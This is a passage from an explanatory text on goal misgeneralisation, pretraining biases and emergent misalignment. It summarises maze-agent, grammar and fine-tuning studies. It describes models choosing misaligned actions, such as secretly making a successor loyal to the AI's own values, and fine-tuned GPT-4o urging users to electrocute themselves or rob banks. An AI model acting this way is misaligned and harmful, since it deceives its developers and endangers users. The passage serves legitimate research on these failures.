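The discount in these experiments was 0.1% per step, so taking ten unnecessary steps in every level reduces the return by about 1%. When $\alpha$ is 1%, a mouse that takes perfect routes to the corner but misses the cheese whenever it is elsewhere scores about as well as a mouse that always finds the cheese but takes ten extra steps. A training run that stops at this score could have produced either mouse.

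Theorem 1 shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, not that it is likely. The mouse that goes straight to the cheese is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and the theorem does not determine which near-optimal policy training will find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of the theorem. An $\alpha$ above $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee safety either. If the shortcut loses only a tenth of the return on disambiguating levels, it remains near-optimal until $\alpha$ exceeds $10\varepsilon$.

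To find out what training does in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments in the first maze and two other environments. One is a maze with a dish that holds the cheese in ambiguous levels and is usually somewhere else in disambiguating ones. In the other, the mouse earns rewards for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels mostly have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Disambiguating levels have ten keys and three chests, so most of the keys are useless. The standard training method, domain randomisation, draws fresh random levels throughout training, with $\alpha$ fixed.

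| Environment | Rival goal | Share of disambiguating levels at which ordinary training succeeded | Number of such levels during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | about 10% | about 156,000 |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | about 1% | about 16,000 |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys as well as chests | about 10% | about 310,000 |

The last column is calculated from the length of training and the settings, assuming each of the 256 parallel copies of the game gets a new level every 128 steps. With smaller shares of disambiguating levels, the agents still did well on ambiguous levels. On disambiguating levels, they earned little of the intended reward but did well at the rival goal, so incompetence doesn't explain the low reward.

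The dish environment's lower threshold is partly due to how the researchers presented the maze to the network. The input has one layer that marks the cheese and six identical layers that mark the dish, to make the dish more attractive as a goal. With only one dish layer, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small values of $\alpha$, but with more layers it was considerably less robust. The two-feature model shows a similar effect, because six copies of a feature act like one feature about 2.4 times as large. Changing the input format can therefore move the threshold without adding any information, so we can't treat 1% or 10% as a property of the task.

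### Training on the levels with the most regret

A different training objective could make the share of disambiguating levels irrelevant. A policy's regret on a level $\theta$ is the best return any policy could get there, minus its own return:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training in effect minimises the average regret over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training adds an adversary, which chooses the mix of levels $\Lambda$ on which the current policy has the most regret. The aim is to find the policy that does best against this adversary:

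$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}\, G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1%, a mouse that always goes to the corner has an average regret of at most 0.001 under the original mix. The adversary can instead choose levels that all have the cheese far from the corner, which raises the same mouse's regret to close to 1.

According to Theorem 2, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every mix of levels, including the mix it meets after training. The mouse sees the whole maze, so some policy takes the best route in every level. That policy has zero regret on every mix, so the minimax regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this value has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst mix, and therefore on all mixes, regardless of the share $\alpha$.

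If the agent can't see everything relevant about a level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much. The guarantee also requires that developers can train the agent on the rare levels and reward it correctly there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. An adversary that amplifies a rare situation would also amplify any mistaken reward for it.

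An adversary that selects levels for the lowest return instead of the highest regret doesn't work, because it can select mazes in which no path leads to the cheese. In tests, about 80% of the levels in this adversary's collection were unsolvable under most training mixes, and the mice didn't learn to act capably even on ordinary levels. No policy can do better on an unsolvable maze, so its regret is zero and an adversary that maximises regret discards it.

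Because no practical algorithm can search over every mix of levels, the methods in the experiments keep a collection of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on those. Prioritised level replay finds candidates by sampling from the ordinary training mix. ACCEL also makes small random changes to levels already in the collection, such as removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. Once it has found a disambiguating level, it can therefore produce many similar ones.

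With the cheese in the corner, all these methods produced the intended behaviour when disambiguating levels made up 1% of the training mix, a share at which ordinary training failed. Some also succeeded at smaller shares. They still failed when disambiguating levels were very rare, because the adversary can't select a level it has never found. At one level in 100,000, the settings imply that prioritised level replay would encounter only about 30 disambiguating levels during all of training. In a separate test, the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese anywhere when it altered a level. This prevented goal misgeneralisation even when the original training mix had no disambiguating levels, but it requires a level editor that already varies the right feature.

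Poor estimates of regret cause a second kind of failure. To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best possible return on a level, which is usually unknown. Practical methods substitute the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. If the agent has never done well there, the estimate is too low and the adversary overlooks the level. This is a particular problem with keys and chests, because an agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck when there are few chests. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The mazes are small enough to calculate the best return exactly, and with that value ACCEL was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share tested.

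### Learning a grammar rule from other sentences

In the mazes, the disambiguating levels test the same skill as the ambiguous ones. Experiments on English grammar show that a network can also get evidence for a rule from a different task. In these experiments, the network must turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. It can follow the linear rule and move the first auxiliary in the sentence, or follow the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, and move the auxiliary of the main clause.

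Both rules move the same word in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule starts the question with "Doesn't". All the questions in the training data were ambiguous, like the first example, but the data also contained statements that the network only had to copy. Some of these were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the second example. Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end.

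Copying doesn't involve moving a verb, so a centre-embedded statement isn't a disambiguating example for the question task, but it does give the network practice with the structure that the hierarchical rule uses. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) argue that predicting such sentences requires a network to match verbs to subjects across an interruption, and that a tree-like representation does this more efficiently than a rule about nearby words.

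They trained 50 small transformers on each dataset, each with a different random seed, which fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Every model answered all the ambiguous test questions correctly. Without centre-embedded statements in the data, however, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule, even when the data included right-branching statements to copy. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, most models learned it.

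In a dataset with 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements to copy, the models reliably learned the linear rule when only 1% of the statements (500 sentences) were centre-embedded. The variety of sentence structures also mattered. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded but used fewer than five structures, the models applied the hierarchical rule to those structures and not to new ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With at least 50, the models reliably learned the general rule. A developer who counts examples without checking their variety could therefore overestimate how much evidence the data contain.

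### What a mean over seeds conceals

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the question experiment with 80 seeds for each mixture of copied statements. They measured accuracy on disambiguating questions, where the hierarchical rule scores 100% and the linear rule 0%. When the share of centre-embedded statements reached 10%, mean accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%. This looks like a threshold above which models mostly follow the hierarchical rule.

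At 10%, some seeds scored 0%, while others scored between 80% and 100%. The models had split into two groups, one for each rule. More centre-embedded statements made the hierarchical rule more likely, but some models still learned the linear rule even when every copied statement was centre-embedded. Zhao and colleagues suggest that even these data may have lacked variety.

Suppose four fifths of the runs end at 100% accuracy and one fifth at 0%. The mean of 80% is misleading because no model's accuracy is anywhere near it. A developer who trains one model gets one that has learned either the intended rule or the shortcut. A researcher who trains three models has a 51% chance ($0.8^3$) of seeing three successes, and might conclude that the data reliably teach the intended rule.

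The median can also make a moderate change in the probability of success look abrupt. If the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60%, the median jumps from 0% to 100%. Zhao and colleagues argue that many apparently sudden improvements in language models arise in this way, because researchers usually train only one model of each size. A gradual change in the probability of learning a skill then looks like a sharp threshold.

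Groups of models with similar average accuracy can also behave very differently. When 90% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, three-layer transformers clustered around 70% accuracy. They applied neither rule consistently, and Zhao and colleagues think these models were too small to learn either. Most of the six-layer transformers scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the larger networks did apply a rule consistently, but the seed still affected which one.

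The researchers also looked at the loss on the disambiguating questions, because loss can vary smoothly and all-or-nothing scoring might have created the two groups artificially. The two groups were still visible, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster.

Some runs don't settle on a rule. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy on disambiguating questions every 2,000 steps and found that it could swing widely during a run while the training loss and ordinary test accuracy stayed steady. The runs that became stable always ended with accuracy near 0% or 100% on these questions. Unstable runs were more common when the data mixed the two kinds of statement. In an unstable run, the rule a developer gets can depend on when training stops.

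The maze thresholds are also averages over seeds, so they could hide similar variation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained mouse per setting with the cheese in 122 positions in the same maze. Some mice reached the cheese in part of the maze but missed it elsewhere. A middling average can therefore come from mice that each succeed part of the time, as well as from a mix of mice that succeed and mice that fail.

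### Comparing the thresholds with the calculations

The mazes required far more disambiguating examples than the seven that were enough for an ideal Bayesian learner. With the cheese in the corner in all but the 1% of levels that were disambiguating, ordinary training included about 16,000 disambiguating levels and still produced the wrong goal. If each provided 6.6 bits of evidence, as in the Bayesian calculation, the two rules' description lengths would have to differ by more than 100,000 bits, instead of 40, to explain the result. Such a large difference is hard to believe for goals as simple as reaching some cheese and reaching a corner.

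More likely, each level provides much less usable evidence than an example in the calculation, where every example came with a label showing the right answer. A mouse that runs to the corner and finds no cheese learns only that its route failed. It gets positive evidence for the intended goal only when it happens to reach the cheese. The training algorithm also limits how far each batch of experience can change the policy, whereas a Bayesian update uses all the evidence in an example at once.

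A Bayesian learner can be slow to abandon a shortcut in reinforcement learning too. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a theory in which the learner may prefer a simple policy with higher regret until it has seen a critical number of trajectories (records of the agent's behaviour), then switch to a more complex policy with lower regret. Since the shortcut's average regret is proportional to $\alpha$, rarer disambiguating levels should delay the switch. In the paper's small gridworld experiment, regret fell in sudden steps as a measure of the policy's complexity rose.

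The two-feature model of gradient descent instead predicts that the number of disambiguating examples matters and their share doesn't. If so, a share ten times smaller should need about ten times as much training. The dish experiments fit this fairly well. At a share of 0.1%, ordinary training failed after 200 million steps, which included about 1,600 disambiguating levels. It gradually stopped failing as training continued to as many as 1.5 billion steps, or about 11,700 such levels. At a share of 1%, 200 million steps included about 15,600 such levels, enough for ordinary training to succeed.

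Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the benefit of longer training as slight, with diminishing returns at smaller shares. That doesn't contradict the prediction, because at a share of 0.01% even 1.5 billion steps would include only about 1,200 disambiguating levels. But the number of levels can't be the only factor, because after equally long training with a share of 1%, the mouse went to the cheese in the dish environment and to the corner in the other maze. We also can't use the two-feature model to calculate how many such levels a real agent would need, because a real agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers.

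Model size can also change the threshold. Zhao and colleagues took pretrained language models, replaced some of their final weights with random ones, and continued training on a mix of news and multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, most runs of a model with 0.5 billion weights failed to give answers in the required format. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them succeeded. A model with 1.5 billion weights succeeded consistently at 10%. The experiment tested whether models recovered a skill, rather than which of two rules they learned, but it also suggests that a threshold found in one model may not hold for another.

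The 10% in the grammar experiments is the share of centre-embedded sentences among the copied statements, so neither calculation applies to it directly. The training data never included disambiguating questions, so the questions themselves favoured neither rule.

The copied statements may instead change how hard each rule is to learn. If a network already represents sentences as trees to predict centre-embedded statements, it has little more to learn for the hierarchical question rule. A network trained on right-branching statements would have to learn the tree structure as well, without doing any better on its training questions. If this explanation is right, the threshold depends on when tree structure becomes worthwhile for the copying task, and we can't work that out by counting disambiguating questions.

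The lack of disambiguating questions could also explain why the seeds remain divided. Runs of the two-feature model remain divided too when they start from large random weights and see no disambiguating inputs. Centre-embedded statements can make the intended rule more likely, but once a run has settled on the linear rule, that rule will not cause errors on any of its training questions.

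## How does pretraining change what fine-tuning teaches?

In the grammar experiments, training a network to copy some sentences also changed the rule it learned for forming questions. Pretraining can have a similar effect on a much larger scale, because a language model predicts billions or trillions of tokens before fine-tuning starts. By then it represents many features of its inputs, which fine-tuning can reuse with little further training. The model has to learn any other feature from the much smaller fine-tuning dataset.

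The two-feature model shows how pretraining can change the outcome. Suppose fine-tuning uses only the ambiguous inputs $(2s, s)$ with label $s$. From zero weights, gradient descent ends at $(0.4, 0.2)$ and outputs −0.6 on the disambiguating input $(-2, 1)$, whose label is +1. Now suppose pretraining on a task that depends on the second feature has left the weights at $(0, 0.8)$. The output on $(2, 1)$ is already 0.8, close to its label of 1, so fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way in the direction $(2, 1)$. It stops at $(0.08, 0.84)$, where the output on $(-2, 1)$ is +0.68. With identical fine-tuning data, the model that starts from zero weights learns the shortcut, while the pretrained model keeps the intended rule.

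In a deep network, pretraining can also change the features. If it halves the first feature and doubles the second, the ambiguous inputs become $(s, 2s)$. Gradient descent from zero weights then ends at weights $(0.2, 0.4)$, and the output on the disambiguating input, now $(-1, 2)$, is +0.6.

For the ideal Bayesian learner, pretraining changes how many extra bits are needed to describe the intended rule. When this gap was 40 bits, the learner needed seven disambiguating examples, because each provides about 6.6 bits of evidence. If pretraining reduces the gap to five bits, one example is enough. If it increases the gap to 100 bits, the learner needs 16.

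Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that pretrained networks can have an entirely different set of inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. Training data can also affect these biases without a separate pretraining stage. Wilson and Frank (2023) reported that the same architectures generalise differently when the distribution of their training data changes. A bias observed after training on one dataset may therefore not be a property of the architecture.

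### Grammar learned in another language

To test whether a preference for one kind of rule over another survives later training, researchers need a second training stage that favours neither. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, ran such an experiment on subject-verb agreement. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, "dogs", while the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "donkey", and would give "plays". If no other noun comes between the subject and the verb, both rules give the same form.

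The researchers used Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian and Japanese to make two 50-million-token corpora for each language. The ambiguous corpus contained only sentences with no noun between subject and verb and no embedded clauses. Half of the other corpus consisted of sentences with both an intervening noun and an embedded clause, which provide evidence for the hierarchical rule. They trained a small transformer on one of these corpora, then froze its layers and continued training on ambiguous English text, so that mainly the token embeddings could still adapt.

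The main test, CLAMS, has 50,400 pairs of artificial English sentences, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence in each pair. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

| First language | Accuracy after ambiguous text | Accuracy after text with evidence | Gain in points | Gain with no shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
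| English | 56.0% | 61.5% | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The gains in the fourth column are small, and only the English and German ones are clearly above zero in a statistical analysis of three training runs per setting. On a second test with 130 naturally occurring sentence pairs, evidence in English raised accuracy by 8.5 points, but evidence in German lowered it by 2.5, which is within the uncertainty. So the support for transfer between languages comes mostly from German and from artificial sentences. There may have been little to transfer from Japanese, because it has very few constructions in which another noun comes between a subject and a verb that agrees with it.

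The last column shows results when Yamaguchi and colleagues gave every shared token a new number in the second stage, so the model could not match the English "the" to the token it had seen in the first. Most of the gain disappeared, even when both languages were English, with the same grammar. Keeping only 1,000 shared tokens restored the gain to 5.8 points for English and 2.7 for German, but those tokens include very common ones and make up roughly half to three fifths of the English text in the second stage.

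The models also may not have transferred a rule. In the English corpus with evidence, verbs were on average 4.3 words from their subjects, compared with 1.6 in the ambiguous corpus, so some of the gain may come from practice at linking words over longer distances. The English-to-English condition is the closest to ordinary fine-tuning, which usually keeps the vocabulary. In that condition, an earlier preference survived eight passes through ambiguous text, but a model that is right on 61.5% of pairs is far from following the hierarchical rule consistently. Developers also usually update all the layers when they fine-tune, which might erase more of the preference or make it easier to reuse.

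### Varied data and positional shortcuts

Pretraining data can also favour a general mechanism without containing any disambiguating examples. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple copying task. Each training sequence has $\ell$ random tokens, a special trigger token, an output token, $\ell$ more random tokens, and the trigger again. The model must then predict the output token.

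One solution is an induction head, an attention mechanism that finds the earlier trigger and copies the token after it. The other is a positional shortcut. Because the two stretches of random tokens are equally long, when the second trigger is at position $T$, the answer is always at position $(T+1)/2$. With $\ell = 3$, for example, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. Both solutions are right on every training sequence, but the shortcut generally fails when the two stretches have different lengths.

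The model in the proof is a one-layer transformer that starts from zero weights and takes one large gradient step on each of its two weight matrices. After these steps, its attention contains a separate positional link for each length $\ell$ in the data. If a share $q_\ell$ of the sequences has length $\ell$, the strength of that link is roughly proportional to $q_\ell/\ell$. The division by $\ell$ arises because an untrained model spreads its attention evenly, so each token in a longer sequence has less influence. The induction head works in the same way at every length, so all the sequences strengthen it together. Kawata and colleagues compare the strongest positional link with this total, and call the result the max-sum ratio:

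$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

The model generalises to unequal stretches if $R$ is below one threshold, and fails on some of them if $R$ is above a second, higher threshold. With $N$ different triggers, both thresholds are of order $1/N$, because the model has to learn the induction link separately for each trigger, while a positional link works for all of them.

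When every sequence has the same length, $R = 1$. When lengths from 10 to 20 are equally common, $R = 0.13$. If 90% of the sequences instead have length 10 and the other ten lengths make up 1% each, $R$ rises to 0.93, because one positional link accounts for nearly all the training signal. Frequency therefore affects which mechanism the model learns, even though every example is equally compatible with both mechanisms.

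Longer sequences also help. With ten equally common lengths, the ratio is 0.34 if they run from 1 to 10 and 0.14 if they run from 10 to 19. Longer sequences take more compute to process, so Kawata and colleagues calculate the mix that needs the least compute while keeping $R$ at $1/N$ or below. That mix uses lengths from 1 to $N$, each with a share proportional to its length. With ten triggers, sequences of length 10 would be ten times as common as sequences of length 1.

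In the one-layer experiments, accuracy on unequal stretches rose as the researchers added longer lengths and fell with more triggers. Many errors were those a positional shortcut would cause, such as copying the token at the midpoint. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend but switched between mechanisms more gradually. The sharp transition may therefore depend on simplifications in the proof, which also includes each preceding token's identity in the model's input.

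The result concerns a model's initial training, not fine-tuning. But a model later trained on data in which position and content agree would probably reuse whichever mechanism it already has. Variety had a similar effect in the grammar experiments.

### Fitting a model's biases to one kind of data

Pretraining stores biases across millions or billions of weights, together with everything else the model has learned. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead put a bias suited to one kind of data into a model's activation functions. They replaced the usual functions in small transformers with two adjustable curves, each defined by 64 numbers, and trained several models at once with the same shared curves. Then they discarded the models' weights, froze the curves, and trained new models from scratch on a second dataset,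 so only the curves' 128 numbers carried over.

The researchers did this with seven datasets of English text, computer code and school mathematics. For each dataset, the curves tuned on it improved on the standard transformer. An earlier search by some of the same researchers had found only small gains on language, but the new method also places a curve before the attention computation, which helped considerably.

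Curves tuned on ordinary English usually helped with code too, and performed about as well as the standard functions on mathematics. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard functions on English and code, and most didn't transfer from one type of mathematical question to another. Tuned curves raised accuracy by 1.3 points when a single model learned many types of question, and by 3.5 to 7.5 points when each model learned only one. A general-purpose design evidently loses some accuracy on each kind of data in order to work on all of them.

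The useful curves must depend on more than how often each token occurs. Teney and colleagues tuned some curves on text with its tokens in scrambled order, which keeps the token counts but destroys the structure, and these curves worked very poorly. They measured accuracy and prediction loss in models with 40 to 120 million weights, and didn't test which of two rival rules a model would learn. But their results show that data can leave a bias in a very compact form, even after every ordinary weight has been reset.

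### What pretraining text says about AI

Pretraining data contain many descriptions of AI systems, including science fiction about hostile machines and research papers on how AI could deceive people. When developers fine-tune a model to act as an AI assistant, the model may draw on these descriptions to predict how such an assistant behaves. Some researchers worry that this leads to self-fulfilling misalignment, in which models behave badly because their training data describe AI systems behaving badly.

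*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of this idea. It compares four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text filtered with a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the text. The last two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories. These documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations, choosing a harmful action in one model's data and the acceptable action in the other's.

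In each test question, the model chose between two actions as an AI assistant. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the assistant's own values. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents per question for each kind of behaviour. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before fine-tuning.

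| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of AI behaving well helped far more than removing discussion of AI did. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it, while the filtered text contains almost no such situations. The documents about misaligned AI had a much weaker effect, and no effect on questions they didn't cover.

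The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the same 2.15 million conversations, and trained them on 270,000 pairs of replies using direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the model with ordinary pretraining chose it 34% of the time. The gap between them narrowed from 36 points before this training to 25 after it.

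Bad examples in pretraining don't always produce bad behaviour. After the further training, the model that had seen extra documents about misaligned AI did better than the one with ordinary pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the increase in misaligned choices lasted. So a document's effect depends on when the model sees it as well as on what it describes.

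Aligned documents also worked when they were added late. Models trained on them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after all further training. Models that instead got a tenth as many tokens of these documents, in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, chose it 15.2% of the time. A developer could therefore try this on an existing model without repeating all of pretraining.

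Training each model was expensive, so the researchers used only one random seed per condition, and their error bars reflect variation in prompt wording. In the grammar experiments, models that differed only in their seed sometimes learned opposite rules. The benefit of aligned documents is unlikely to be due to chance in one run, because it appeared again when the researchers added the documents at other stages. The comparison between ordinary and filtered text has less support from repeated results.

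Choosing between two written options is also very different from taking actions over many steps. The documents may have taught the models which option an AI is supposed to pick without changing much else. The further training was simpler than what leading developers use, and its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. Training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have removed more of the difference between the models.

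### Human-like biases from data that nobody has fully read

Griffiths and colleagues argue that pretraining can give networks biases towards rules and towards combining familiar parts in new ways. Many researchers used to think such biases required built-in symbolic mechanisms. Griffiths and colleagues connect this with meta-learning, in which a network is trained on many small learning problems until it becomes good at learning new ones. Predicting varied text can work like this, because each document is its own small learning problem. If people wrote the data, the resulting biases may resemble human ones, and a short set of fine-tuning examples would then be more likely to teach a model what its designers meant.

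These biases take a lot of data to acquire. Griffiths and colleagues note that language models train on trillions of words, whereas a child needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, and that models trained on only that much are much less impressive. Models also resemble people only in some ways. Knowledge of the world interferes with both models' and people's judgments about whether an argument is logically valid, but a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can cause models, unlike most people, to respond unsafely to a dangerous request.

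It is also unclear how far ordinary next-token training produces such biases in small models. Children learn that names for objects usually go with shape, and use this when they hear a new name. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained transformers with up to 25.6 million weights on invented sentences in which each noun had its own shape word. Given two shape words, the models always picked the right one for nouns from the training data, but for new nouns they were right only 50% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. This is weak evidence that the models failed to learn that nouns go with shape, because nothing about an unfamiliar noun seems to indicate which shape word is right. A model that had learned the general pattern would also score about 50%.

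Another, more informative test by Cacioli involved nouns whose constant property was texture instead of shape. The models chose the right texture word at least 98% of the time when the sentence had its usual frame, but at most 24% when given only the noun. They had apparently learned which words fit a sentence template, which predicts the training data as well as learning what kind of thing each noun names.

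The less hopeful reading is that pretraining makes the result of fine-tuning depend on data that no developer has fully inspected. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that understanding how data shape a model's internal structure is necessary for making AI systems safe. They draw on singular learning theory, which describes how a Bayesian learner divides its belief among regions of weights. For a region around a solution with average loss $\ell_n$ on $n$ examples, the negative logarithm of its unnormalised probability is approximately

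$$n\,\ell_n + \lambda \ln n,$$

and the learner prefers the region where this is lowest. The number $\lambda$ measures the solution's complexity. It is lower when the loss stays low over a larger volume of nearby weights.

If all the examples are ambiguous, two solutions can have the same loss, so the first term favours neither. If one has a $\lambda$ that is lower by 2, the odds in its favour grow as $n^2$, so going from 1,000 ambiguous examples to a million multiplies them by a million. Ambiguous examples left the odds unchanged in the earlier Bayesian calculation because it compared two fixed rules. Here each solution is a region of weights, and more data shrink the part that still fits, faster for the more complex solution. So a developer can't expect a larger fine-tuning set to correct an unwanted preference if the new examples are as ambiguous as the old ones.

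The prior over weights doesn't appear in the formula, because its effect stays roughly constant as $n$ grows. If we treat pretraining as such a prior, it should matter most when the fine-tuning set is small, and enough disambiguating examples should eventually outweigh it. However, gradient descent isn't a Bayesian learner, and the theory doesn't give the number of examples a particular model would need.

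Ordinary tests of ability may also miss differences in what pretraining has taught. After all further training, the model with aligned documents throughout scored 51% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the model with ordinary pretraining scored 53%. Both scored 62% on following instructions. The model with ordinary pretraining scored as much as 11 points higher on some reasoning tests, but it also chose the misaligned action far more often.

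## Why does narrow fine-tuning change behaviour in unrelated settings?

Fine-tuning a language model to write code can also change how it responds on other subjects. The model uses the same weights for all of them, and a dataset of coding tasks has no examples of how to answer someone who is bored or short of money. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues found that a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. They named this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

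### The insecure-code experiment

The dataset paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. After training on it, OpenAI's model GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity, among other things (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

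Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, so garbled text was excluded. The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

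In a control experiment, users said they needed the insecure code for a security course. The code was nearly identical, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the model learned something from what the code implied about its author. A person who slips a flaw into someone else's program is probably malicious, but one who writes it for a class probably isn't.

Every example in the original dataset fits both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when asked for code", and a broad one, "act harmfully", so the average loss can't distinguish between them.

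The control result may not hold for smaller models. Nadaf fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on both datasets and collected 400 answers from each fine-tuned version. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational dataset 4.5% to 8.0%, whereas in the original experiment insecure code produced more misaligned answers. In the first step of training, insecure code did push the model towards misaligned answers more than the educational dataset, as expected, on 69% of 75 groups of test questions. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets had in common, and ordinary friendly conversations pushed the model in the same direction slightly more than insecure code did.

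### Bad advice and persona features

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer. Every model trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and no model trained on correct answers did. When asked for ten ways to make money fast, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

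Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain some of that gap, because the grader treated absurd or satirical replies as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong answers produced more of them.

Models also became misaligned when they were trained by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues take this result as a sign that the broad behaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In the reasoning they wrote out before answering, some of the models described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona.

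To look for such a representation, the OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to describe the first network's activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input) as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features, learned from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions had risen most after fine-tuning. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and ten had notable effects.

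The strongest of the ten features was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model's answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activity also rose more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

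These results support the persona account. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, because many kinds of people wrote the text. Later training makes it answer as one character, the helpful assistant. When the fine-tuning data contain bad advice, the model can lower its loss by shifting towards characters who give bad advice, and those characters also behave badly on other subjects. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep its characters rich and distinct.

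"Persona" is a simplification even in the OpenAI results. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched any single feature.

### Old bird names and favourite sports teams

If fine-tuning selects a character, harmless data should be able to select one too. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, and when discussing other subjects it began to act as if it were living in the 19th century.

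One explanation uses Bayes' rule. The training answers could have come from an ordinary modern assistant, a 19th-century writer, or a modern person who is old-fashioned only in using old names for birds. Suppose the modern assistant gives each old name a probability of 1% and the other two give it 50%. Each example is then $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits of evidence against the modern assistant, so 20 examples provide about 113 bits, enough to rule it out. The examples don't change the odds between the other two, because both give each name the same probability. Pretraining sets those odds, and it favours the 19th-century writer because the pretraining data contain many 19th-century texts and hardly any by people who are old-fashioned only about birds.

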